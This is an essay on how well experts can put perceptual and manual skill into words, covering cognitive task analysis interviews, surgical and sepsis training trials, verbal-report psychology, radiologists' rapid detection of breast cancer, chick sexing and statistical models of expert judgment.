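A third problem is that the items themselves can be incomplete. One decision on the colonoscopy list is to "determine how much you can push without causing harm". A surgeon who told the resident to judge this would get full credit without saying how much is too much, which the surgeon presumably feels through the scope. Shadbolt's example of a rule from a geologist's interview, that a rock with large grains formed deep underground, has the same gap because it doesn't say what counts as large.

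Researchers can avoid some of the circularity by comparing interviews with a list that already exists. Zehnder and colleagues describe CDM interviews in which Beth Crandall's team asked neonatal nurses how they had detected early sepsis. Of the cues the nurses had used to diagnose it correctly, 36 per cent were missing from the medical literature and training materials. This is a sound measure of what those sources lacked, because they didn't depend on the interviews, but it doesn't measure what the nurses couldn't put into words. One of the new cues, "sick eyes", is almost as vague as "look of the baby".

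### How many experts are enough

The obvious remedy for omissions is to ask more people. Suppose that each expert states a given item with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k experts states it is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them leave it out. The table shows the result for three hypothetical kinds of item. The 0.66 is borrowed from the average prompted recall in the cricothyrotomy study, and the other two values are invented.

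| Chance that one expert states the item | 1 expert | 3 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.66 | 66% | 96% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| p = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Interviewing three experts is enough to find items that most experts mention when asked, but far too few to reliably find items that only one in ten mentions. Interviewing more experts will not reveal items that none of them can state.

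Real skills presumably mix all three kinds. A craft might have 100 pieces of knowledge, of which 50 have p = 0.66, 30 have p = 0.1 and 20 have p = 0. On average, the first interview would yield 36 items, the second about 14 new ones, the third 6, and the fourth 3 or 4. By then most interviewers would conclude that they had nearly everything, but they would have only about 60 of the 100. They would be missing all 20 items that experts can't put into words, and in a craft such as pottery those might be what makes a potter good.

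In the same invented craft, a study of this type would greatly understate how much experts leave out. After three interviews, the gold standard list would have about 56 items, and each expert would have stated 36 of them, or 64 per cent. The researchers would report that experts omit roughly a third of what they know, when the true figure is nearly two thirds.

If many items have been mentioned by only one expert, there are probably others that no expert has mentioned yet. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. But this reasoning only works for items that experts sometimes mention, so it can't account for items with p = 0.

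There is little published advice on how many experts a CTA needs. Sullivan and colleagues used three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that a valid CTA needs between two and five experts. They say that the right number for surgery is unknown, and that different experts might have given different results. Under the formula, two to five experts would recover 88 to 99.5 per cent of the items with p = 0.66 but only 19 to 41 per cent of those with p = 0.1. The recommendation suits knowledge that most experts can readily report when questioned.

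Interviewing many more experts would take a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. An interviewer would need 29 experts to have a 95 per cent chance of hearing an item that each expert mentions with probability p = 0.1. At an hour per expert, that would take between 870 and about 1,000 hours, not including the time to write rubrics or test questions.

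Better questions reduce the number of experts needed for a given level of coverage. At the cricothyrotomy study's unprompted rate of 44 per cent, it takes six experts to reach 95 per cent coverage, but at the prompted rate of 66 per cent it takes three. This is probably the best practical argument for CTA in these studies. It fits the claim by Clark and colleagues that one CTA interview beat several unaided ones, though their single interview is weak evidence.

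The formula also overestimates how much similar experts will cover between them, because it treats their omissions as independent. Surgeons in one department have often learned from the same teachers and may all leave out the same things. The three colonoscopists worked at one institution. Zehnder and colleagues warn that knowledge from a specialist hospital may not carry over to one with few resources, and that doctors, nurses, midwives and respiratory therapists may describe the same resuscitation quite differently. Three experts from different places will probably fill more gaps than three from the same department, but they will also disagree more, and someone will have to decide whether a disputed item belongs on the list.

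### Comparing ways of asking

If the questions matter more than the number of experts, it helps to know which method works best. In *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995) sort the methods into three families: analysis of an expert's usual tasks, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal how experts reason without necessarily asking them about it. They also review the few studies that had compared methods. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) had complained in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* that there was very little formal evidence about which methods were efficient, and set out to supply some.

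They compared four elicitation techniques. In a structured interview, the elicitor asks planned questions. In protocol analysis, the elicitor records an expert solving a problem, usually while thinking aloud, and analyses the transcript. In a card sort, each card names an object or concept, and the expert sorts the cards into piles and says what the cards in each pile have in common. In a laddered grid, the elicitor builds a hierarchy by asking the expert what kinds of thing a concept includes and what it is a kind of.

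Burton and colleagues tried all four methods on two classification tasks, with eight experts in each. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, although it was commonly used. This is a problem for anyone planning to collect expert data by asking people to narrate their work, which is easy to set up and feels natural. Experts thinking aloud decide what to mention, so the method cannot prompt them for what they habitually leave out.

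An efficient technique may still miss what experts perceive. A card sort can produce many clean distinctions in an hour because experts are asked only for distinctions that have names. Burton and colleagues didn't test CDM, so their ranking doesn't show whether going back over a real incident brings out more perceptual cues than thinking aloud does. It may well do so, because CDM interviewers ask about cues directly, whereas people thinking aloud tend to report reasons and next steps, which are easier to say while working. But when an expert thinks aloud while looking at photographs, researchers can check the comments against the photographs, which they can't do with a remembered fire.

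In the 1990 paper, Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing about the subject through knowledge elicitation as if they were experts. These people built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. So a list that looks sensible, even a long one, is poor evidence that it contains an expert's knowledge. A builder could run the same check today by giving the interview to a few outsiders, or to a language model, and seeing which items they also produce. Those items may be true and worth including, but the builder didn't need an expert to get them.

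Shadbolt recommends always combining interviews with other methods, and contrived tasks seem the most promising addition for bodily skills. Card sorts, for example, normally use words, but they also work with objects. A potter could sort lumps of clay by feel into ready to throw and not ready, without giving reasons. The piles would record a judgment the potter may have no words for, and a researcher could measure the moisture and stiffness of each lump to see how the piles differ.

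## Trials of training built on elicited knowledge

To count what experts leave out, researchers need a list of what experts know, and that list also comes from experts. Training trials avoid this problem. Researchers interview experts, turn the answers into a lesson, and give it to one group of novices while another group gets an ordinary lesson on the same task. If the first group performs better, something the experts said must have conveyed part of the skill, even if nobody can tell which statement did.

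This reasoning works only if the two lessons differ in content alone, which is rare. We also learn less from a failed trial than from a successful one, because the experts may have left out the important part, or the novices may have forgotten what they read or lacked the practice to use it.

### The size of the gains

A meta-analysis from 2013 pooled controlled studies from various fields. It compared training based on CTA with training whose designers had found their content in some other way, and put the average advantage at g = 0.871. Hedges's g is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations:

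g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and N is the total number of people. The first term is a correction, needed because small samples tend to produce overestimates of the difference. With 22 people it shrinks the estimate by about 4 per cent.

Suppose ordinary training gives an average test score of 60, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.871 would put the CTA group's average at 68.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the CTA group would score higher than about 81 per cent of the group with ordinary training.

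That is a large effect for a change in teaching material. But it is an average over a fairly small number of studies, and the effects varied substantially with the CTA method and the setting, so a new project shouldn't count on 0.871. The measure also depends on how much the learners differ from one another. If everyone in the example had been at the same stage of training and the standard deviation had been 5, the same 8.7 points would have given a g of 1.74.

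### Surgical trainees and medical students

Surgery has the most detailed evidence. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, found 12 studies, ten of them randomised trials, with 327 participants in total. They separated procedural knowledge from technical performance. Researchers usually tested procedural knowledge with multiple-choice questions or by asking trainees to talk through the operation. Examiners scored technical performance while trainees operated on simulators, synthetic models or, in one study, real patients. The standardised mean difference in the table is the same kind of measure as g, and the last column again assumes a bell curve.

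| Outcome | Trials pooled | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average CTA learner would beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural knowledge | 4 | 1.36 | 0.67 to 2.05 | 91% |
| Technical performance, surgical trainees | 4 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.96 | 98% |
| Technical performance, with a medical student trial added | 5 | 1.58 | 0.31 to 2.85 | 94% |

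Lessons made largely from experts' words appeared to improve manual skill more than knowledge, which is odd. The intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. If it is, the scoring may explain some of it. Examiners gave overall ratings, and a trainee who knows the next step will hesitate less and probably look more skilled, even if their sense of touch is no better.

Medical students benefited less from CTA training. Seven trials compared technical performance, and CTA training produced better results in five. The other two, which taught emergency cricothyrotomy and keyhole removal of the gallbladder, were the only ones that used medical students alone. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use this kind of lesson. A trainee who has handled the instruments can relate a new decision rule to experience that a student lacks.

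The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. Both student trials also failed to report how the CTA was done, so their lessons may simply have been worse. A third trial, *Trauma simulation training* (Bhattacharyya, Sugand and colleagues, 2018), taught 22 medical students how surgeons fix a broken thigh bone by passing a metal rod down its centre. Students who got the CTA lesson did score higher on knowledge of the procedure, but those scores didn't measure whether they could have inserted the rod.

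### Problems with the comparisons

The gain in the thigh bone trial is also hard to attribute to what the experts said. Three trauma surgeons agreed on the steps, decision points and likely errors, and the researchers presented these in text, sound and pictures. The comparison group got a standard operating manual. The students may have learned more because the surgeons supplied information the manual lacked, or because the multimedia format was better to learn from than a manual.

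Edwards and colleagues raise this problem and cite, as some reassurance, a trial in which a CTA study day and a CTA multimedia tool worked equally well. But both groups got CTA content. A better test would give the comparison group an equally polished multimedia lesson written by a surgeon who had not been interviewed.

Small trials can also miss real effects. If the true advantage were 0.87, a trial with 11 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Yet *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Anderson, deMeireles and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 publications on CTA, mental rehearsal and similar training, and all 11 supported it. Either the effect in surgery is much larger than 0.87 or some disappointing results went unpublished. Edwards and colleagues looked for unpublished work but found only four theses, all of which duplicated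 published papers.

Much of the orthopaedic research also comes from Imperial College London, including the thigh bone trial and the Edwards meta-analysis. Two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on one of the trials it reviewed. This doesn't make the results wrong, but replications by unconnected groups would be stronger evidence than further trials from the same group.

Few new trials have appeared since. *Cognitive task analysis (CTA) in orthopaedics*, by Gill, Ahmad and colleagues, argues that CTA has become essential to surgical training and cites six works as further evidence since a 2020 review. Three of these are trials that Edwards and colleagues had already counted, one demonstrates a tool from one of those trials, and one is a protocol for a study of automated telemedicine. The sixth, *Training Surgeons to Perform Arthroscopic All-Inside Meniscal Repair*, by Karamchandani,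 Bhattacharyya and colleagues, is the only later trial, and it tested a CTA teaching tool for repairing torn knee cartilage. Gill and colleagues concede that researchers have barely explored whether the gains carry over to real operations.

The trial in which trainees inserted catheters into the large veins of real patients is therefore especially valuable. The CTA group performed better and had no complications, while the comparison group had two. The difference in complications could easily be chance, but the better performance at least shows that the benefit isn't limited to simulators.

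### The Cincinnati sepsis scenarios

Most of these trials taught learners through text, pictures or a course. The sepsis project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital used simulation to recreate what the experts had described. For *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition* (2016), Patterson, Militello and colleagues interviewed four interns, four senior residents and six faculty doctors. The experts described more hypothesis testing than the novices did, and more moments when a case went against their expectations.

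The team used the 23 incidents from these 14 interviews to write six scenarios for the hospital's simulator. In several of the real cases, the child had got worse slowly, which made the early signs easy to miss, so the scenarios began earlier in the illness than simulator training usually does. One scenario looked like simple fluid loss until further signs pointed to sepsis. In the only one without sepsis, the child had an abnormally fast heart rhythm that doctors can easily mistake for sepsis.

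The team then had to turn the cues described in the interviews into things trainees could see, hear and touch. It iced the mannequin's limbs, showed videos of skin, and used a voice modulator that let the instructor answer as an infant, a toddler or a school-aged child, so that trainees could judge the patient's mental state for themselves. Simulator training had often left such cues out because they were hard to reproduce, but the interviews gave the hospital a reason to include them.

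The team learned from the interviews which cues to build, but someone still had to decide how cold a foot should feel and which video showed a worrying refill. The clinicians on the team presumably decided this by touch and by eye. Their perceptual judgment therefore went into the scenarios without anyone having to put it into words, and trainees could learn by feeling the cold foot. Any success would be due partly to the interviews and partly to the clinicians' judgment.

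Geis and colleagues (2018), in *A Validation Argument for a Simulation-Based Training Course*, tried the scenarios on 18 doctors: six novices, six at an intermediate level and six experts. Each went through three sepsis cases. Doctors recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 runs, and the experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times the novices' (interval 0.5 to 13.8).

Suppose novices recognise sepsis in 25 per cent of cases, which is odds of one to three. Multiplying those odds by 2.6 gives a rate of 46 per cent for experts. The interval around that estimate would run from 14 to 82 per cent, so the experts could be somewhat worse than the novices or far better. Militello treats the result as evidence that experienced doctors were more likely to recognise sepsis in the scenarios, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion.

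The study tested the scenarios by comparing doctors who already differed in experience. It did not measure whether anyone improved with training. Geis and colleagues call their evidence "incomplete" and conclude only that the simulations were valid enough to justify using them to train novices.

The evidence that trainees improved is informal. The hospital now runs the sepsis scenarios in 45 two-hour sessions a year, and faculty report that residents now recognise sepsis better. Staff later missed a series of sepsis cases in units that the trained residents did not cover. Militello calls this a natural experiment but grants that "we cannot know for certain". The abstract of the same work is worded less carefully, stating that the training "has improved sepsis recognition and patient outcomes".

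Those units differed in patients and staff as well as training, since some were surgical and some had only advanced practice nurses. Militello gives no rate of missed cases for either group of units. The hospital has since begun training nurses in the units that missed cases, so it could compare the rate there before and after training, which would be much better evidence.

Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined CDM interviews with a survey of sepsis leaders to plan a simulation course for nursing students. Their 2026 study, *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method to derive nursing student training requirements*, covers what the course should contain, but a later trial would have to test whether it works.

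### What a human learner supplies

Even a perfect trial would measure what a lesson adds to what a person already knows and can do. Someone who reads "check whether the feet are cold" can feel cold by touch and knows from years of experience how warm skin usually is. They also know that a child who has just come in from the snow may have cold feet for another reason. The lesson doesn't need to include any of this because every reader already has it.

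Text that helps human novices won't necessarily help a model trained on it, because the model may lack abilities the novices already have. The sentence about cold feet is useless to a robot without a temperature sensor. A robot with one still needs to learn which readings count as cold, how firmly to hold the foot and when to discount the result.

Text that fails to help human novices may still be useful to a model. A medical student may not benefit from a lesson because there is too much to remember in one sitting, which is much less of a problem for a machine. On the other hand, a lesson that helps a trainee a great deal may add little to a language model's knowledge if the model has already been trained on so many surgical textbooks that it covers the same material.

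The obvious remedy is to run the trial on the model. A developer could give one copy the interview material and another copy an ordinary manual of similar length, then compare how well they do the task. Written questions alone would not be enough to test physical work, since a model might learn to answer them without being able to use the cues they mention.

The physical part of a skill can be hard to test, as Militello found in a pilot study of a 30-minute app that taught people to spot and fix badly applied tourniquets. Her team's tests of knowledge, error recognition and transfer to new situations distinguished novices from skilled performers. The physical test, in which learners checked tourniquets on mannequins and corrected any errors, did not distinguish the trained group from the untrained one. It included only two tourniquets, and the error was so conspicuous that nearly everyone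 got it right. The mannequins also didn't bleed, so some of the most important cues were missing.

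## Laboratory experiments on putting perception into words

Laboratory experiments are the most direct check on whether the reasons people give for a judgment are the real ones. If people say that a feature affected their judgment, the experimenter can remove it and see whether the judgment changes. An interviewer can't do this with a fire commander who says he judged a fire by the colour of its smoke, because the interviewer can't go back and change the smoke. However, most of the experiments use students on simple tasks, not experts at work.

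### Two theories of verbal reports

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, were sceptical that people can accurately report the reasons for their judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered.

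Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked to explain a judgment work out what would plausibly lead someone to it and report that, rather than recalling how they reached it. Sheerness is a plausible reason for liking stockings, unlike their position on the table. On this view, people give correct reasons when the real cause also happens to be plausible.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by having women read a long file on someone applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. A second group, the observers, never saw the file and guessed what effect such details would have. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

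| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers accurately reported what had influenced them only when they rated intelligence, and there the observers did just as well. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is demanding but useful for anyone who pays experts for explanations.

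They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. Their article is perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, according to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, who nevertheless knew of no research programme continuing its work.

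Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to. In their model, people can report whatever is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items, and some of what passed from there into long-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 can report getting 315 along the way, because they had to hold that number in mind, but someone adding 3 to 4 can report the 7 and not how they got it. If an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer, which is how Ericsson and Simon explain the errors Nisbett and Wilson found.

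As people practise a skill, they become able to report less of how they do it. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which typically runs faster than one interpreted line by line but no longer exposes its intermediate results. A novice may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert cannot.

Neither article tested craft workers, but both have implications for them. Suppose a potter says she can tell when clay is ready from its stiffness. Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to give that answer, because potters generally believe it. She may be right, but someone who had read a pottery manual would say the same. For Ericsson and Simon, the reliability of her report depends on whether she was attending to stiffness at the time. As an apprentice she probably was. After twenty years she may recognise good clay at a touch and notice only the verdict,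 in which case her answer is an inference or a memory of her training. But if an odd batch made her stop and press it again, she was attending to something, and she could probably say what it was if somebody asked her at once.

Both theories give builders reason to distrust experts' explanations of quick, routine judgments. The theories differ over slow judgments, and a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier favours Ericsson and Simon. Maier gave people a hint while they worked on a puzzle whose solution was to make a pendulum. Nisbett and Wilson cite the experiment because many solvers did not report that the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that these were the solvers who said the answer had come to them in a single step, and that everyone who described more than one step remembered the hint.

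Their theory also gives qualified support to CDM, which is a form of retrospective report. They prefer questions about a specific event to questions about how someone generally works, but a CDM interview may come months after the event. They also warn that answering "yes" to "Did you use X?" is weaker evidence than mentioning X unasked. The cricothyrotomy surgeons reported many more steps when prompted, so an interviewer who wants a fuller account has to accept some loss of certainty. The interviewer can at least record which cues the expert volunteered and which came only after a leading question.

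### Skill that outruns report

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people learn to control fairly complex systems simulated on a computer, then gave them a written questionnaire about how the systems worked. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Psychologists use the term implicit learning when people get better at something without becoming able to explain it.

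People who got the instruction and also talked aloud as they worked did control the systems better, so the two kinds of knowledge may not be entirely separate. Talking aloud without instruction made no difference. Perhaps the talking made people apply what they had just learned. Good controllers might also do badly on a questionnaire because they keep the system close to its target. They see fewer of its possible states than people who struggle with it, so they have less experience to draw on when answering questions about those states.

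Radiologists supply more striking evidence, and they are real experts. Evans, Haygood and colleagues, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists rated how abnormal each one looked and then tried to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. The researchers measured detection with d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

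d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that the radiologist calls abnormal, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal images that they call abnormal. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. When the radiologists saw a single breast, their d′ was 1.16, which is equivalent to being right about 72 per cent of the time with no bias towards either answer. But they did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was.

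Radiologists could also tell, less reliably, when they were looking at the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one (d′ of 0.59, or about 62 per cent). Differences between the left and right breasts, which radiologists look for, are unlikely to explain their performance, because they still did better than chance when the two images came from different women. Dense tissue, a known risk factor, is also an unlikely explanation, because other radiologists' density ratings had almost no correlation with how abnormal the images looked at a glance. Whatever the radiologists were picking up was mostly in the fine detail. Images that kept only the fine detail gave a d′ of 0.97, against 0.26 for images that kept only the coarse structure.

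In the last experiment, the radiologists saw small patches, each about an eighth of a breast. Their d′ for lesion-free patches from women with cancer was only 0.33 to 0.40. If eight such patches provided independent evidence, combining it perfectly would multiply d′ by √8, giving 0.93 to 1.13. The radiologists' d′ for a whole breast was close to this, so a faint signal spread through the tissue could account for their performance.

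Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that anyone detects a cancer without some idea of where it is. They tested 12 experienced readers on images with a single definite mass and showed some of the images for only a quarter of a second. In dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, readers who had correctly reported a mass clicked on it 10.8 per cent of the time, against 4.4 per cent by chance. When the researchers accepted any click within 27 millimetres, the figure rose to 20.4 per cent, against 9.1 per cent by chance. Lucky guesses could explain the cases in dense breasts where readers seemed to detect a mass without knowing its location.

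Carrigan and colleagues are probably right about definite masses. But in earlier work, Evans and her colleagues also used architectural distortions, which have no clear edge to click on. Poor aim also cannot explain the result for the healthy breast, which had no mass to find. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) found that 23 radiologists did better than chance on images taken before any sign of the cancer was visible.

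These experiments tested whether radiologists could locate what they had sensed, but nobody questioned them at length about how the tissue looked. They might have been able to say something about it, though it is hard to see how an interviewer would get from "it looked wrong" to a usable description of a texture spread across the whole breast.

Novices can learn to sense abnormalities in medical images without a description of what to look for. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), 15 people with no medical background had nine training sessions in which the only feedback was the correct category for each image. Twelve of them got better at judging every type of mammogram in the study. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a similar result for 20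 novices and images of tissue samples. A neural network could learn from the same images and a reliable record of who had cancer.

### Whether the tests of awareness were fair

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences comes from poor tests of what people know. A fair test, they say, has to meet four criteria:

- Reliability: people's answers should not depend on things that have no effect on the behaviour, such as a wish to look sensible.
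- Relevance: the questions should ask about the information people actually use.
- Immediacy: the test should take place during the task or as soon as possible afterwards.
- Sensitivity: people should have the same cues in front of them when they answer as when they acted.

The stockings study fails on relevance. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they would end up with the pair on the far right, because the stockings were identical. They would be telling the truth when they said that they had judged by quality and that position had not influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views an apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

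The same criterion undermines many studies of implicit learning. In a typical one, people study strings of items that follow hidden rules, learn to recognise new strings that fit, and cannot state the rules. But they may never have learned the rules and may instead be comparing each new string with ones they remember, which they might report if asked about it. An interviewer who asks an expert for "the rule" makes the same mistake if the expert works by comparing cases.

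Berry and Broadbent's questionnaire also looks weak by these standards, because people filled it in after the task. Newell and Shanks also cite later research in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's finding.

Shanks and Newell concluded that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcomed their advice on methods but thought this scepticism was unwarranted. In their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell stood by their position and said many of the commentators had supported it.

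The dispute matters less for perceptual skill than it seems to. Newell and Shanks explicitly exclude the visual system's processing of basic features from what they count as decision making, so their argument doesn't settle how a radiologist comes to see a texture as abnormal. A verbal report can also pass all four of their tests and still be no more useful in a rubric than "look of the baby".

Newell and Shanks also draw a distinction that interviewers could use among failing to notice a cue, noticing it without realising that it predicts anything, and knowing that it matters but being wrong about how much weight one gives it. They cite Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study of neonatal nurses as a possible example of the second. Interviews about past cases can still bring out such cues if analysts count them, as in the 1995 study of bowel disease. Checking the weights instead requires comparing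 what experts say with a statistical model fitted to their judgments.

### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks as soon as they hatch, but day-old males and females look almost the same. Professional sexers tell them apart by opening the vent under the tail and looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. A one-page instruction sheet nevertheless captured a surprising amount of this seemingly inarticulable knowledge.

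For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar began with 18 published photographs, nine of each sex. Biederman had studied these pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing what separated males from females. The researchers then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and watched him work. They asked him to circle the important region in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

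The researchers turned the contrast between male and female chicks into a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. It explained where to find the bead and said that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Students and academics with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 photographs twice, and only one of the two groups read the sheet in between. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, also sorted the photographs.

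| Group | Correct on first test | Correct on second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | not retested |

After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which was higher than the correlation between one half of the professionals and the other (0.57). This is good evidence that the shape of the bead accounts for much of what professionals see in these photographs, and that the novices had not just found a different cue that worked.

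This result doesn't show that a minute's reading made novices better chick sexers than people who had done it for decades. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types. Weighting the scores by how common each type is raises the professionals to 84.1 per cent and the instructed novices to 89.8, but professionals reported reaching about 99.4 per cent on the job, at nearly a thousand birds an hour. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to earn anything. A sexer who was right 89.8 per cent of the time would have lost about $27 on every thousand birds.

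Photographs also leave out the handling of a live chick. The sexer holds the bird in one hand, empties the gut, and opens the vent with gentle pressure from both thumbs and a forefinger. The sexer has to work quickly because the procedure puts the chick at risk. If the bead is hard to read, the sexer can squeeze and release it and watch the shape change. In one photograph, a female's bead faced the camera in a way that made it look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their novices could have matched professionals at work, since handling the bird takes dexterity and a sensitive touch.

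Even the visual part of the skill involved more than the rule. The professionals estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types whose beads did not show the usual contrast, and for those they seem to have relied on remembering similar birds. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of the rare types would speed up this learning. Training data for a model would probably also benefit from combining a stated rule for the common cases with many labelled examples of the exceptions.

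Although the sheet worked, it is hard to tell whether Carlson had left this knowledge out or could not put it into words. Some sexers did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could express part of it. Yet none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of the two shapes in training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having an expert check their work. Carlson could point to the right place and recognise the right description, but the researchers produced it. It is therefore worth asking an expert to circle things and choose between sketches before concluding that they cannot explain what they see.

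This worked because there was a small region to circle and one simple contrast inside it. The radiologists' first impression of a mammogram may not be based on either, in which case pointing would not produce a rule.

### Narrating a skill

If experts can say something useful about what they perceive, the cheapest way to collect it would be to film them talking as they work. Ericsson and Simon think that saying only what is already on their minds may slow people down a little, but usually should not change how they do the task. Asking people to explain themselves is different because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise ignore. Berry and Broadbent's finding that talking aloud on its own had no effect fits this view.

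People can say little or nothing while doing some tasks. Four of Biederman and Shiffrar's five chick sexers said they could not talk while sexing a chick, although all five could work with music on. Ericsson and Simon report that people handling mechanical puzzles tend to say things like "yep" and "dammit" and little about what their hands are doing. A narrated recording of such work may therefore have the least speech during the steps that a dataset builder most needs explained.

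Describing something can also make people worse at recognising it later. In experiments published in 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those people were 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. Many laboratories repeated the experiment together in 2014 and found a smaller effect that depended on timing. People who wrote the description straight after the video did 4 points worse than those who wrote none. Those who wrote it 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up, did 16 points worse.

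In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson found a similar effect in golf putting, which is a practised skill, unlike remembering a stranger's face seen once. Their golfers learned a putting task, then either described in detail what they had done or did an unrelated verbal task. Among the better players, those who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts to return to their earlier standard. Describing it did not harm the weaker players. This fits Polanyi's warning about the batsman who looks at his bat, but even the better players had only intermediate skill, and a single experiment is weak evidence about master craftsmen.

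A builder can easily avoid this risk by filming the expert working in silence first and asking for explanations afterwards, either over the recording or on a separate take that isn't used as a demonstration. Experts judging finished work should give their rating before their reasons. It may also be worth asking for one rating after the first glance and another after a careful look. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* did this with 19 radiologists and 60 cases, and found that the half-second impression added evidence missed in the full reading.

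## Statistical models of expert judgments

Researchers use judgment analysis to estimate what an expert's ratings depend on without asking the expert to explain them. They choose cases whose cues are known, have the expert judge enough of them, and fit an equation that predicts the judgments from the cues.

Newell and Shanks describe a study in which family doctors read about 130 hypothetical patients. Each description gave 13 cues, such as age, cholesterol level and high blood pressure, and the doctor decided whether to prescribe a drug. The researchers fitted a separate equation for each doctor:

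predicted judgment = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃

Each x is the value of a cue, and each b is the weight the doctor seems to give that cue. Researchers can then ask the doctor how much each cue mattered and compare the answers with the fitted weights.

### The lens model equation

If the researcher also knows how each case turned out, a second equation can predict the outcomes from the same cues. Psychologists call the comparison between the two the lens model, because the expert sees the outcome only through a "lens" of cues. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, splits an expert's accuracy into parts:

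r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Every letter is a correlation.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | How closely the expert's judgments match the outcomes |
| Re | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgments |
| G | How closely the two equations' predictions agree, which depends on whether the expert weights the cues sensibly |
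| C | How closely the expert's departures from their own equation match the outcomes' departures from theirs |

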